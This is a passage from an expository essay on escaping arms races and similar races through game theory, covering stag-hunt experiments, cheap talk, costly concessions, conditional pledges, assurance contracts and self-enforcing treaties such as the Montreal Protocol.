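Also in 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, reached a similar result for parties who hardly reason. These parties mostly do what would have been best against recent behaviour, and occasionally make a mistake.

Suppose there are ten parties, each facing the other nine in pairs, round after round, with L = 35. A party stops if at least 75% of the others stopped in the previous round. If all ten are stopping and two race by mistake, the other eight still see seven of nine stopping (78%), and all ten stop in the next round. If three race by mistake, the other seven see only six of nine stopping (67%), so they race in the next round, and all ten race in the round after that. To return to all ten stopping, eight parties would have to stop by mistake in the same round.

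If each party errs independently in one round out of a hundred, three or more mistakes coincide about once in 9,000 rounds, and eight or more about once in 200 trillion. So over a long enough time the population spends almost all of it racing. Theorists call an outcome *stochastically stable* if the share of time spent in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. In two-by-two games like this one, the stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant one. At L = 45 the numbers of mistakes needed to start and end the race are reversed, so three parties stopping by mistake are enough to end it.

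Few real races last 9,000 rounds, and many involve the same two or three parties throughout. For such races, the calculation is probably useful for the number of mistakes it gives, not for its very long-run result. A few accidents or misreadings can end a joint stop with a critical belief of 0.75, but a race with the same payoffs will not end by accident.

### More than two parties

Suppose a single racer is enough to spoil the result, so a party that stops gets R if all the others stop too and S otherwise. The critical belief now applies to the probability that all the others stop. If there are four others and A thinks each will stop with probability q, independently of the rest, then all four stop with probability q⁴. With a critical belief of 0.75, q⁴ must be at least 0.75, so A must be at least about 93% confident that each of them will stop.

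| Number of other parties | Confidence needed in each if p* = 0.75 | If p* = 0.5 | If p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 93% | 84% | 71% |
| 9 | 97% | 93% | 86% |

So stopping can be the safer choice with one rival and a reckless one with nine, though nobody's payoffs have become any worse.

These numbers are so high because of two assumptions. The first is that the four other parties decide independently. If they all respond to the same event and will either all stop or all race, 75% confidence in each is enough. The second is that stopping is worthwhile only if everyone stops. If it is still worthwhile when one of the four keeps racing, A needs only about 76% confidence in each, instead of 93%. In practice, the harm a single holdout can do may matter more than the number of parties.

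### Groups that all want the same thing

Economists have tested these ideas on people who play for money and can't talk to each other. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) used a stag hunt with seven levels instead of two. Each person chose a number from 1 to 7 and was paid based on that number and the lowest number anyone in the group chose.

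Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same game with every payment 40 cents lower. Everyone earns 90 cents if all choose 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1. A person who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. Anyone who undercuts the others by choosing a lower number than everyone else reduces their own pay.

A player choosing between 7 and 1, who expects the others to do the same, does better on average with 7 only if the probability that all the others choose 7 is above 0.5. That requires just over 50% confidence in the partner in a pair, but about 95% confidence in each of the other 14 players in a group of 15.

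Van Huyck and colleagues ran seven groups of 14 to 16 people, and after the third round the lowest choice in every group was 1. But 12 of their 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. Weber combines these sessions with several later experiments. The lowest choices in the fifth round show how quickly coordination fails as groups get larger.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
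|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Size may not explain the whole difference. A person in a fixed pair also learns about one partner and can be patient with them. Lecture slides from UC San Diego report that results for players who changed partners every round fell somewhere in between, with play shifting somewhat from the risk-dominant choice toward the payoff-dominant one as players gained experience.

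These groups show that a bad outcome can last even when no one is greedy and everyone agrees on what would be best. They are a good guide only to races in which the least cautious party determines the result for everyone. A race to release a technology that could cause a single shared disaster may be one example. The groups are a poor guide to advertising wars, because a shop that keeps advertising takes some of its rivals' customers but does not wipe out everything those rivals saved by stopping.

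### Does risk dominance predict what people do?

Dal Bó and colleagues found that this is only roughly true. They pooled eight earlier experiments on two-person stag hunts, with 970 participants, and then ran their own. In the new experiment, students played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters got 60 each, while the payoffs for mismatched choices varied from game to game. The table gives six of the 16 games, with critical beliefs calculated from the payoffs.

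| Critical belief | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |

People chose stag more often when the critical belief was low, and the differences between games grew with experience. But there was no sharp change at 0.5, the point below which stag is risk dominant. In the last round, people chose stag more often in a game with a critical belief of 0.80 than in one with 0.47. Results also varied between groups playing the same game. When the critical belief was 0.43, more than 90% of one group ended up choosing stag, and fewer than 20% of another.

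The setting mattered too. When other students played only the game with a critical belief of 0.62, without the other 15 games on the screen, stag became more common over time instead of collapsing. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether the complexity of the task explained the difference, but a version with five choices instead of two gave much the same result as the simple game.

We can therefore use the critical belief to judge which of two races would probably be easier to leave, but not whether the parties to a particular race will leave it. If students with identical payoffs can end up at 90% or at 20%, there is little reason to expect a formula to predict what three governments will do.

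The size of the loss from a wrong guess may also matter, and the critical belief doesn't capture it. The critical belief depends on the ratio of P − S to R − T, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged, even though players then lose ten times as much by guessing wrong. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games that all had a critical belief of 0.8 but differed in how much players lost by guessing wrong. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds. People moved towards the inefficient outcome more readily when the losses were larger.

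Differences in risk could also explain that result. In the game where a wrong guess lost the most, the payoff from hare varied only a ninth as much as the payoff from stag, so hare was an unusually safe choice. In the game where a wrong guess lost the least, it varied two thirds as much. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that separated the effect of risk from the effect of losses from wrong guesses. Increasing those losses had no effect when the relative riskiness of the choices stayed the same, but people chose hare much more often when stag became riskier compared with hare. For a race, this suggests looking at how widely the results of stopping vary as well as at the critical belief.

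### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

In the minimum-effort experiments, large groups that had fallen to the lowest choice did not recover on their own. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied how to help such groups recover. Participants played employees of a firm, and their pay depended on the lowest effort any of them chose. At first the reward for coordinating was low, and most groups settled on low effort. Coordination improved when Brandts and Cooper raised the reward, but large increases worked no better than small ones. When they later cut the reward, groups that had reached higher effort mostly stayed there.

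A temporary change can have a lasting effect because it changes what people expect of each other. In the invented race, suppose each party is 30% confident that the other will stop. At L = 35 the critical belief is 75%, so they race. If an alarming accident convinces both that L is 45, the critical belief falls to 25% and they stop. After a while, each has seen the other stop and may be 90% confident. If the alarm then fades and L returns to 35, the critical belief rises back to 75%, but both are now confident enough to stay stopped. The finding that small increases worked as well as large ones fits this account, since a raise that everyone notices gives everyone the same reason to expect a change. This doesn't show that a small scare can end an arms race, because the employees risked little by trying a higher effort for one round, while a state that disarms for a year may not get a second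 try.

Weber found that starting small was another way out. In his growth sessions, two people played first, and others joined over 22 rounds until there were twelve. When newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, several groups reached twelve members with a lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group managed this when newcomers had not seen the results, and neither did any of five groups that started with twelve. If two parties visibly stop racing and hold to it, a third might likewise join them. But Weber's newcomers earned a fixed fee while they waited to join, whereas rivals outside a small group that had stopped would still be racing.

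### An arms race with nothing to win

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, designed an experiment in which fear was almost the only reason to join an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, two players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery, either could buy a weapon for AU$1, and either could pay AU$1.50 to strike. A strike by the better-armed player took everything the other had won in the lotteries, cut the victim's later earnings to a tenth and left the victim unable to strike back. If the two were equally armed, a strike ruined both.

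Neither weapons nor strikes earned the players any money. In the thirteenth and final round, players could only choose whether to strike, and a player who cared only about money would not pay to do so. That removes the reason to buy a weapon in round 12, or to strike in that round to save the cost of future weapons, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If all the players cared only about money, and all knew this, they would never arm.

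Even so, they spent an average of AU$7.22 each on weapons, out of a possible AU$12. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a weapon in every round. The other 17 pairs became unequally armed at some point, and in 13 of them the better-armed player struck, usually as soon as the advantage appeared. Three people struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear and nothing to gain. Some players would apparently pay to hurt a stranger, so it was not foolish to be afraid. The experiment is not quite a pure stag hunt, because players had some doubt about what the other player wanted, as in most real arms races.

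Abbink and colleagues also changed the conditions. When players couldn't see each other's weapons, strikes fell to only 3 of 29 pairs, but spending was about the same, at AU$7.60. When one player began half a weapon ahead, so that the two could never be equal, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. When unequal players could also divide AU$7 between them in every round, strikes occurred in 7 of 26 pairs, but spending on weapons didn't fall. Fewer strikes therefore didn't mean a less expensive race. Letting rivals see each other's weapons also carries a risk, because it can show one of them when to attack.

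### From students to states and firms

Abbink notes in a survey of conflict experiments that the laboratory lets a researcher change one condition at a time, but its artificial setting may make the results a poor guide to the world outside. Some of the differences between laboratory races and real ones are likely to skew the results in a particular direction.

*Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) found that teams coordinated on better outcomes than individuals did. States and firms also decide through groups, so they might coordinate better than individual students do in experiments.

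The difference in stakes probably has the opposite effect. Dal Bó and colleagues found that attitudes to risk made no difference to their results, but the students in their experiment were playing for about $35. A government that could lose a war by stopping alone may want much better odds than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that parties care only about the average result. Aversion to risk raises the critical belief, so students may be more willing to stop than a state facing the same payoffs on paper.

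Rival governments and firms can also talk to one another, which none of these players could do.

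## Can talk, signals or a first step start a joint exit?

A promise to stop is *cheap talk* if a party can make it without giving anything up and isn't bound by it. In a stag hunt, such a promise could still end the race by raising each party's confidence that the others will stop above the critical belief, since stopping is then in each party's own interest. Whether it can do this depends on whether a party that intended to keep racing would have made the same promise.

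### Why a promise to stop may carry no information

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, propose two tests for a statement of intent. It is *self-committing* if the speaker, expecting to be believed, wants to carry it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants to be believed only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. A promise to stop in a prisoner's dilemma fails both.

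In a stag hunt, a promise to stop passes the first test, but the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that it can fail the second. In his example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, she gets 8 because she has no competition, and the other gets nothing. Suppose Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits. She still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because that raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. So she will say "I plan to hunt stag" whether or not she means it. Calliope knows this, so on Aumann's argument she learns nothing from the promise, and she needs to be 87.5% sure that Artemis will hunt stag before she does so herself.

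The argument applies whenever T is greater than P. It does not apply to Skyrms's version of the hunt, where a hare is worth 3 whatever the other man does. But it does apply to most races, because a party that keeps racing is better off if its rival stops. In the invented race with L = 40, a party that races gets −1 if its rival stops and −9 if it doesn't, so it has a much stronger reason to lie than Artemis has.

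John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Aumann's argument changed Harsanyi's mind, and in 1995 he wrote that he would now use only risk dominance to select an equilibrium.

Joseph Farrell had already replied in 1988 that it matters when the speaker decides what to do. If Artemis has chosen rabbits before she speaks, Aumann is right. If she speaks first and decides afterwards, she may reason that Calliope probably believed her, which makes stag her own best choice, so she keeps her promise. Both accounts are consistent, and logic alone can't settle which one describes real hunters. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help real hunters a good deal in choosing stag together.

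### Experiments with promises

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, studied a game in which the safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did, so T and P were equal and Aumann's argument did not apply. The risky choice, which corresponds to stopping, paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing to a player who made it alone. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, as reported in Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), both players made the risky choice 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could announce a choice, and 90% when both could.

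*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared this game with one in which T was greater than P. The 160 participants in Manchester played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" before choosing freely.

| T | R | P | S | Both stopped, no messages | Both stopped, with messages | Joint promises to stop that both kept |
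|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 2% | 70% | 137 of 148 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 5.5% | 18.5% | 32 of 130 |

More than 80% of the announcements in each game were promises to stop. Players kept 87% of these promises in the first game but only 45% in the second. Talk also did some harm in the second game, where one player stopped alone in 47% of pairs, up from 27% without messages. The critical belief was slightly higher in the second game (0.875 against 0.8), but that probably explains little of the difference, since people played the two games similarly when they couldn't talk.

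Clark and colleagues then tried a third game, in which a player who raced wanted the other to race too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Players mostly did what they had agreed. But only about half of the announcements were promises to stop, and many pairs used their messages to settle on the worse equilibrium, which paid each player 900 instead of 1,000.

Charness got a very different result in Barcelona. In his experiment, only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking a slip of paper. T was greater than P in all three of his stag hunts, and the critical beliefs ranged from 0.67 to 0.88.

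| Game and order of events | Both stopped |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message and then choice | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice and then message | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message and then choice | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to stop, but only about one in ten of those who promised did, so the students were willing to break a written promise. The results for the stag hunts support Farrell, though the 38% is an average across groups that behaved very differently. Of the six groups that chose before they wrote, two nearly always stopped, two soon almost never did, and two remained mixed. On the strictest statistical test, these six groups did not differ significantly from groups without messages.

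The payoffs don't explain why Manchester and Barcelona differed. When Charness used the payoffs from the second Manchester game, both players stopped in 84% of cases. He suggests three possible explanations but doesn't choose between them. Two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, a mark on paper may be more convincing than a message on a screen, or the two groups of students may have had different expectations of their fellow players.

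A government that orders its next weapons and then offers to stop is like a student who chose first and wrote the message afterwards. Its rival usually can't tell whether the order or the offer came first, so the 86% probably overstates what a promise can do between governments.

### How a little fear spreads

The players in these experiments knew each other's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study what happens when each party is slightly unsure what the other wants. An example with invented numbers shows how their model works.

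Two states each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that doesn't build while its rival does loses 10. Building lowers a state's payoff by c, which covers everything that makes its leader reluctant to build, such as scruples or better uses for the money. Only the state itself knows its c, and its rival considers every value between 0 and 8 equally likely. A lead is worth only 0.08, so any state with c above 0.08 is a stag hunter. That leaves a 1% chance that a state will build whatever its rival does.

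A state that thinks its rival will build with probability p does better by building if its own c is below 10p + 0.08(1 − p). If p is 1%, this limit is about 0.18, and 2.2% of possible states have a c below it. Each state must therefore allow for a 2.2% chance that its rival builds, which raises the limit to 0.30. That covers 3.8% of possible states, and so on. By the eleventh round of this reasoning, more than half of possible states would build, and by the fourteenth all of them would. In the only equilibrium, both states always build, even though there is a 98% chance that both are stag hunters.

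Carlsson and van Damme's argument about private estimates uses similar step-by-step reasoning, but its parties estimate the same danger and end up at the risk-dominant choice. Here the two states' costs are unrelated, and risk dominance makes no difference. Two states with costs of 7 would have a critical belief of only about 0.3 if they knew each other's costs. Without that knowledge, they still build, because each is certain that the other will.

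Fear spreads to every state if, for every cost c, the share of states with costs below c is at least c divided by the loss from falling behind (here 10). Baliga and Sjöström call this the *multiplier condition*. It fails if too few states are easily frightened. Suppose 1% were bent on arming and all the rest had costs between 4 and 8. Even the least reluctant of the rest would build only if it put the chance that its rival builds at least at about 40%. It puts that chance at only 1%, so it doesn't build, and neither do the states with higher costs. Fear also spreads this way only if each state is unsure of the other's cost. If one state's cost were public and not very low, there would be an equilibrium in which that state and almost any rival refrained from building.

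### How talk can contain it

The two states can now each send a message, "dove" or "hawk", before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the arms race remains certain if reluctant states are supposed to say "dove" and tougher ones "hawk". A state determined to arm wants its rival unarmed, so it would rather say "dove" too.

They do find an equilibrium in which talk helps and the toughest states lie. Solving their equations for the example gives three groups of states.

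| Cost of building | Share of states | Message | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.12 | 14% | Dove | Builds, whatever the rival said |
| 1.12 to 1.58 | 6% | Hawk | Stops if the rival said "hawk", otherwise builds |
| Above 1.58 | 80% | Dove | Stops if the rival said "dove", otherwise builds |

The middle group says "hawk" because these states care most about guessing their rival's move correctly, and after a "hawk" each side knows exactly what the other will do. Their honesty also stops fear from spreading from one state to the next. When both sides say "dove", each puts the chance that the other is lying at about 15%. At that risk, only states with costs below 1.55 would build, but every state with a cost between 1.12 and 1.58 has already said "hawk", so fear doesn't push any more states to build.

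Talk raises the share of encounters in which both states stop from zero to about 65%. In another 22%, one state stops while its rival builds weapons. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of talk can rule out such betrayals, because a state determined to arm will never admit it. They give the comparison of the Anglo-German naval accord of 1935, which Hitler never meant to respect and which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one.

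Their main theorem is that arms races almost disappear if states bent on arming are rare enough. In this example, both states stop in 95% of encounters only when such states are about one in 10,000. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, so the theorem shows what talk could achieve but doesn't guarantee it. They add that talk doesn't help if each side fears a false alarm in the other's warning system.

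### Concessions that cost something

A party can make its intentions more believable by doing something that an exploitative party would not do. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy parties are. He discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

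The invented race shows how this works if we treat the risk as a fixed loss. Everyone knows that A has L = 40 and would stop alongside a rival like itself. B may also have L = 40, or it may have L = 10 and race whatever A does. B can make a concession, such as scrapping some equipment, and A will stop if this convinces it that B has L = 40.

- If B has L = 40, convincing A changes B's payoff from −9 (both race) to 0 (both stop), so B would pay up to 9.
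- If B has L = 10, convincing A changes its payoff from −3 (both race) to 2 (B races alone), so B would pay up to 5.

A concession that lowers B's payoff by between 5 and 9 therefore shows that B is cooperative. A smaller concession doesn't show this, because an exploitative B would make it too, and a larger one isn't worth making even for a cooperative B.

There may be no range of concessions that a cooperative B would make and an exploitative B would not. If an exploitative B valued a lead at 9 instead of 4, it would give up as much as 10 to deceive A, which is more than a cooperative B would give up to be honest. The range also depends on B's expectations. If a cooperative B thinks A has only an even chance of responding, it will give up at most 4.5, so a concession of 6 that would have worked before is now too large.

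Political scientists disagree about how often states can find a suitable concession. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, and that this makes competition inescapable even between benign states. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and report strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. Their results are evidence that people respond to costly signals, but they don't show whether a general would find a suitable concession.

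Sometimes a statement is credible because of the costs it leads others to bear. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that cooperative leaders can reveal their true preferences just by announcing that they intend to cooperate, if firms under strong competitive pressure then make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation.

### Going first in small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a programme of *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other side to reciprocate but does not demand it. It keeps making small concessions for a while even if the other side does not respond, and makes larger ones if it does. It always keeps enough weapons to defend itself. A halt in nuclear testing, such as the one that began in 1958, suits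 the programme because the side that halts can resume.

Psychologists tested GRIT mainly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and generally found that people cooperated more with a partner who announced conciliatory moves and then made them. In a 1987 experiment by Plous, a period of unconditional cooperation worked better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that GRIT's success depends on what the rival wants. Farrell and Rabin note that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they were in a stag hunt, and want to cooperate if the other player does, so the laboratory results may overstate how well GRIT works.

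In a related setting, past actions seem to affect cooperation more than messages do. Feltovich studied a trust game, in which an investor can hand money to an allocator who may keep all of it. Cooperation rose substantially when investors could see the allocator's previous decision, but a message from the allocator had little effect.

Small steps also limit what a party loses if its rival doesn't follow. The economist Joel Watson has modelled partnerships that *start small*, in which two parties unsure of each other's motives begin with little at stake and raise the stakes over time. Suppose that for one party, A, continued racing is worth 0, a joint stop is worth 10, and stopping alone costs 20. A thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival, B, is honest and would keep to a joint stop. Stopping all at once is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11 on average, so A races. But if A goes a tenth of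 the way and continues only if B follows, it risks 2 instead of 20. If a dishonest B would refuse that first step, the plan is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 on average, so A should try it.

However, a dishonest B may match the first step so that it can cheat later. Suppose B would get 10 from a joint stop and 15 from racing while A stops, and a proportionate share of these for each part of the way. If B refuses to match A's first tenth, it gets 1.5. If it matches that tenth and then races when A goes the rest of the way, it gets 1 + 13.5 = 14.5. Both honest and dishonest Bs therefore match the first step, so A learns nothing from it, and the plan is worth −8.9 to A. A dishonest B would prefer to cheat at once only if the first step covered more than three quarters of the way, but a first step of much more than a fifth is too risky for A.

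Ten equal steps protect A better, even if they reveal no more about B. If B matches nine steps and cheats on the tenth, A has gained 9 and lost 2. But if the last step is known in advance, A may refuse to take it, and if B foresees this, it has reason to cheat earlier. The protection also depends on A seeing whether B has matched each step before A takes the next. And some steps may be more dangerous than others. A state with thousands of warheads can give up a hundred without much worry, but for a state with only a hundred left, a few hidden warheads on the other side could be decisive.

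If both parties really are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather keep racing even if the other stopped, so a concession can't reveal a hidden willingness to stop together. Each would hold back only if racing now left it worse off later.

Farrell and Rabin give the example of two firms that compete in the same market year after year. If both care enough about future profits, each may restrict its output for as long as the other does. An opening offer of "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a firm gains for a while from its rival's cut even if it doesn't plan to make one itself. By Aumann's argument, such offers should be harmless to customers. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking to each other about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports the law.

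## How can each party bind itself only if the others do?

An offer like "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" achieves little in a prisoner's dilemma because both firms remain free to go back on it. A *conditional commitment* is a binding promise to stop that takes effect only if named others, or a set number of them, are also bound.

### A pledge that needs two signatures

In the invented race with L = 10, T is 2, R is 0, P is −3 and S is −7. Racing is dominant, so both parties race and each gets −3. The table shows what A gets when both parties are offered a pledge to stop that is void unless both sign.

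| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 0 | −3 |
| **A refuses** | −3 | −3 |

If B signs, A gets 0 by signing and −3 by refusing. If B refuses, A's signature changes nothing. Signing is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. An ordinary pledge would have bound A to stop even if B refused, in which case A would have got −7.

A can work out that it should sign the pledge without knowing what B wants, because the pledge binds A only if B signs too. In the version of the race where a disaster would lose A 40 and B only 10, both race without the pledge, and A gets −9 and B gets −3. If both sign, each gets 0. Two stag hunters who each mistake the other for an aggressor have the same reason to sign, because they would lose nothing if an aggressor refused.

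Signing is only weakly dominant, so both parties refusing is also an equilibrium, and a small cost of signing makes it harder to leave. Suppose signing costs 0.1, perhaps in lawyers' fees or embarrassment at home. A then gains 2.9 by signing if B signs and loses 0.1 if B doesn't, so the decision to sign is a stag hunt with a critical belief of about 3%. In general, the critical belief is the cost of signing divided by R − P. A wider gap between R and P therefore makes signing easier, although it had no effect on how sure a party had to be when there was no pledge. This means it helps to persuade the parties that their race is terrible.

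A party signs only if it prefers a joint stop to what it expects if the deal fails. Parties in Deadlock therefore refuse, because they prefer a joint race to a joint stop. In Chicken, a party that expects its rival to back down would rather race alone than sign.

The argument also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the pledge is binding. After both sign, either party could still raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by racing while the other stops. If nothing prevents this, both race and each is back at −3. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* makes the same point about countries that promise to match each other's emissions cuts. If they are free to break their promises, the promises are cheap talk, and the only equilibrium is the one that would exist without them.

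The second assumption is that whoever enforces the pledge can see whether each party complies. A penalty for racing does not deter a party that can race in secret. How quickly others find out also matters.

### Thresholds, holdouts and free riders

With more than two parties, someone has to decide how many must sign. Suppose there are five parties, and each party that stops loses 4 but provides a benefit of 2 to every party, including itself.

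| Number that stop | Each party that stops gets | Each party that races gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | – |

A party that stops loses 4 and gains 2, whatever the others do. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, and each of the five gets 0 when each could have had 6 if all had stopped.

The *participation threshold* is the number of parties that must sign before the pledge binds any of them. With a threshold of five, signing is weakly dominant, as it was with two parties. Signing gets a party 6 instead of 0 if the other four sign, and otherwise makes no difference. But a single holdout blocks the pledge. If each party independently signs with 95% probability, the pledge takes effect only 77% of the time.

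A holdout may also have a good reason to refuse. If stopping cost one party 11 instead of 4, it would get −1 from a joint stop, and the other four would each lose 6 if it refused. They could pay it 0.5 each to sign, which would leave it with 1 and each of them with 5.5. But the prospect of such a payment gives a party whose real cost is 4 a reason to claim that it is 11.

With a threshold of three, no single party can block the deal, but signing is no longer a dominant strategy. A party wants to sign if exactly two others do, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. If three others have already signed, it gets 6 by staying out and only 4 by signing. So if the pledge takes effect, it does so with exactly three signatures. The three signatories then get 2 each, and the two free riders get 6 each.

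Each party would rather be one of the free riders. If they can't settle who signs, each may sign or refuse at random. They are in equilibrium when each signs about 54% of the time, because signing and refusing then have the same average payoff. The pledge takes effect only 57% of the time, and each party's average payoff is about 2.4.

A threshold of five looks better, provided the parties can't lower it later. If one party refuses, the other four still gain by stopping without it, since they get 4 each instead of 0. A party that expects them to do so can expect 8 from refusing and 6 from signing. One of the remaining four may then hold out too, hoping the other three will stop without it. Once only three remain, another refusal would leave too few parties to gain from stopping. Three is therefore Schelling's *k* for this race, the smallest group that gains by stopping together. To make a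 higher threshold credible, the parties have to bind themselves both to stop if the holdout joins and not to stop if it refuses.

### Paying the willing if the deal fails

In economics, an *assurance contract* is a promise to contribute only if enough others do. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to keep out a flood. A resident who works on the dike gets 900 if the others work too, but loses 100 if they don't, because a lower dike is useless. If the others build the dike without him, he gets 950.

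The mayor first announces that work will start only if enough people turn up. This ensures that nobody wastes his effort, but a selfish resident still stays at home, because he gets 950 if others do the work and 900 if he helps. The mayor then announces that work will start only if everybody in town agrees to help. A resident whose neighbours have all agreed now gets 900 if he agrees too and 0 if he refuses. But if he thinks one of them will refuse, he has no reason to go to the town hall, and his absence gives the others a reason to stay at home too.

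Tabarrok's remedy is a *dominant assurance contract*. If enough people accept the contract, they pay an entrepreneur, who provides the good. If too few accept, the entrepreneur pays a bonus to those who did. When the contract requires everyone to accept and costs each person slightly less than the good is worth to them, each person does better by accepting, whatever the others do. Everyone therefore accepts, and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus.

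The same idea would strengthen the pledge between A and B. Suppose a sponsor offers 0.5 to any party that signs when the other refuses. If B refuses, A gets −2.5 by signing and −3 by refusing. If B signs, A still gets 0 by signing and −3 by refusing. Signing is now strictly better in both cases, so A no longer needs to guess whether B will sign.

According to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that such contracts increased the provision of public goods. They work best when the sponsor knows what a deal is worth to each party. Tabarrok also considers a large group whose members privately value the good at anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time. For this reason, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, an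 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions. In a race, a sponsor that mistook a party in deadlock for one in a prisoner's dilemma would pay the bonus to that party's rival.

### Treaties that nobody enforces

States often write a participation threshold into a treaty, so that it enters into force only after a set number of them have ratified it. Early signatories therefore do not have to stop racing alone. But nobody can make states keep the treaty afterwards, so theorists ask which agreements they would keep without being forced.

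An agreement is *self-enforcing* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains how members can deter departures without a court. They do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. Doing less punishes the country that left, but it also hurts the remaining members.

In the five-party race, the self-enforcing agreement has three members, even without a written threshold. If one member leaves the agreement, the other two would get 0 if they still stopped racing, so they have no reason to stop. The member that left therefore drops from 2 to 0. An outsider has no such reason to join, because the three members will stop whether or not it does.

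Adding more parties doesn't enlarge the agreement. If there were 50 parties with the same costs and benefits, a joint stop would give each of them 96, but the self-enforcing agreement would still have only three members. Each member would get 2, and each of the 47 free riders would get 6. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also finds that such agreements can do little, using two models. In one, countries choose whether to sign a single agreement. In the other, they interact repeatedly and can use only punishments that they would not agree to cancel.

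McEvoy finds that when members have to pay for enforcement, fewer agreements are worth forming, but those that form have more members. Suppose each member in the invented race pays 2 for inspectors. Three members would then gain nothing by joining, so a worthwhile agreement needs at least four. With ten parties in the race, the total payoff rises from 48 with three members and no inspectors to 56 with four members and inspectors. With only five parties, it falls from 18 to 16.

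A treaty can also put countries that don't join at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and tightened those limits over time. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that the treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals, and that Barrett regards this as a lesson for climate agreements.

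Suppose that in the five-party race every signatory cuts off some trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 1 for each signatory. Once three parties have signed, an outsider gets 6 − 3 = 3 by staying out and 4 by joining, so it joins. The last outsider then gets 8 − 4 = 4 by staying out and 6 by joining, so it joins too. Three signatures now lead to five, and no one gains by leaving. But if the pledge needs three signatures, nobody signing is still an equilibrium, so the parties no longer face a prisoner's dilemma but still have to get started together. *Earth stewardship* describes this kind of change, and attributes Montreal's success partly to the threat of trade restrictions.

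The example leaves out what the restrictions cost the signatories, who lose trade too. If that cost were high enough, outsiders might not believe the threat.

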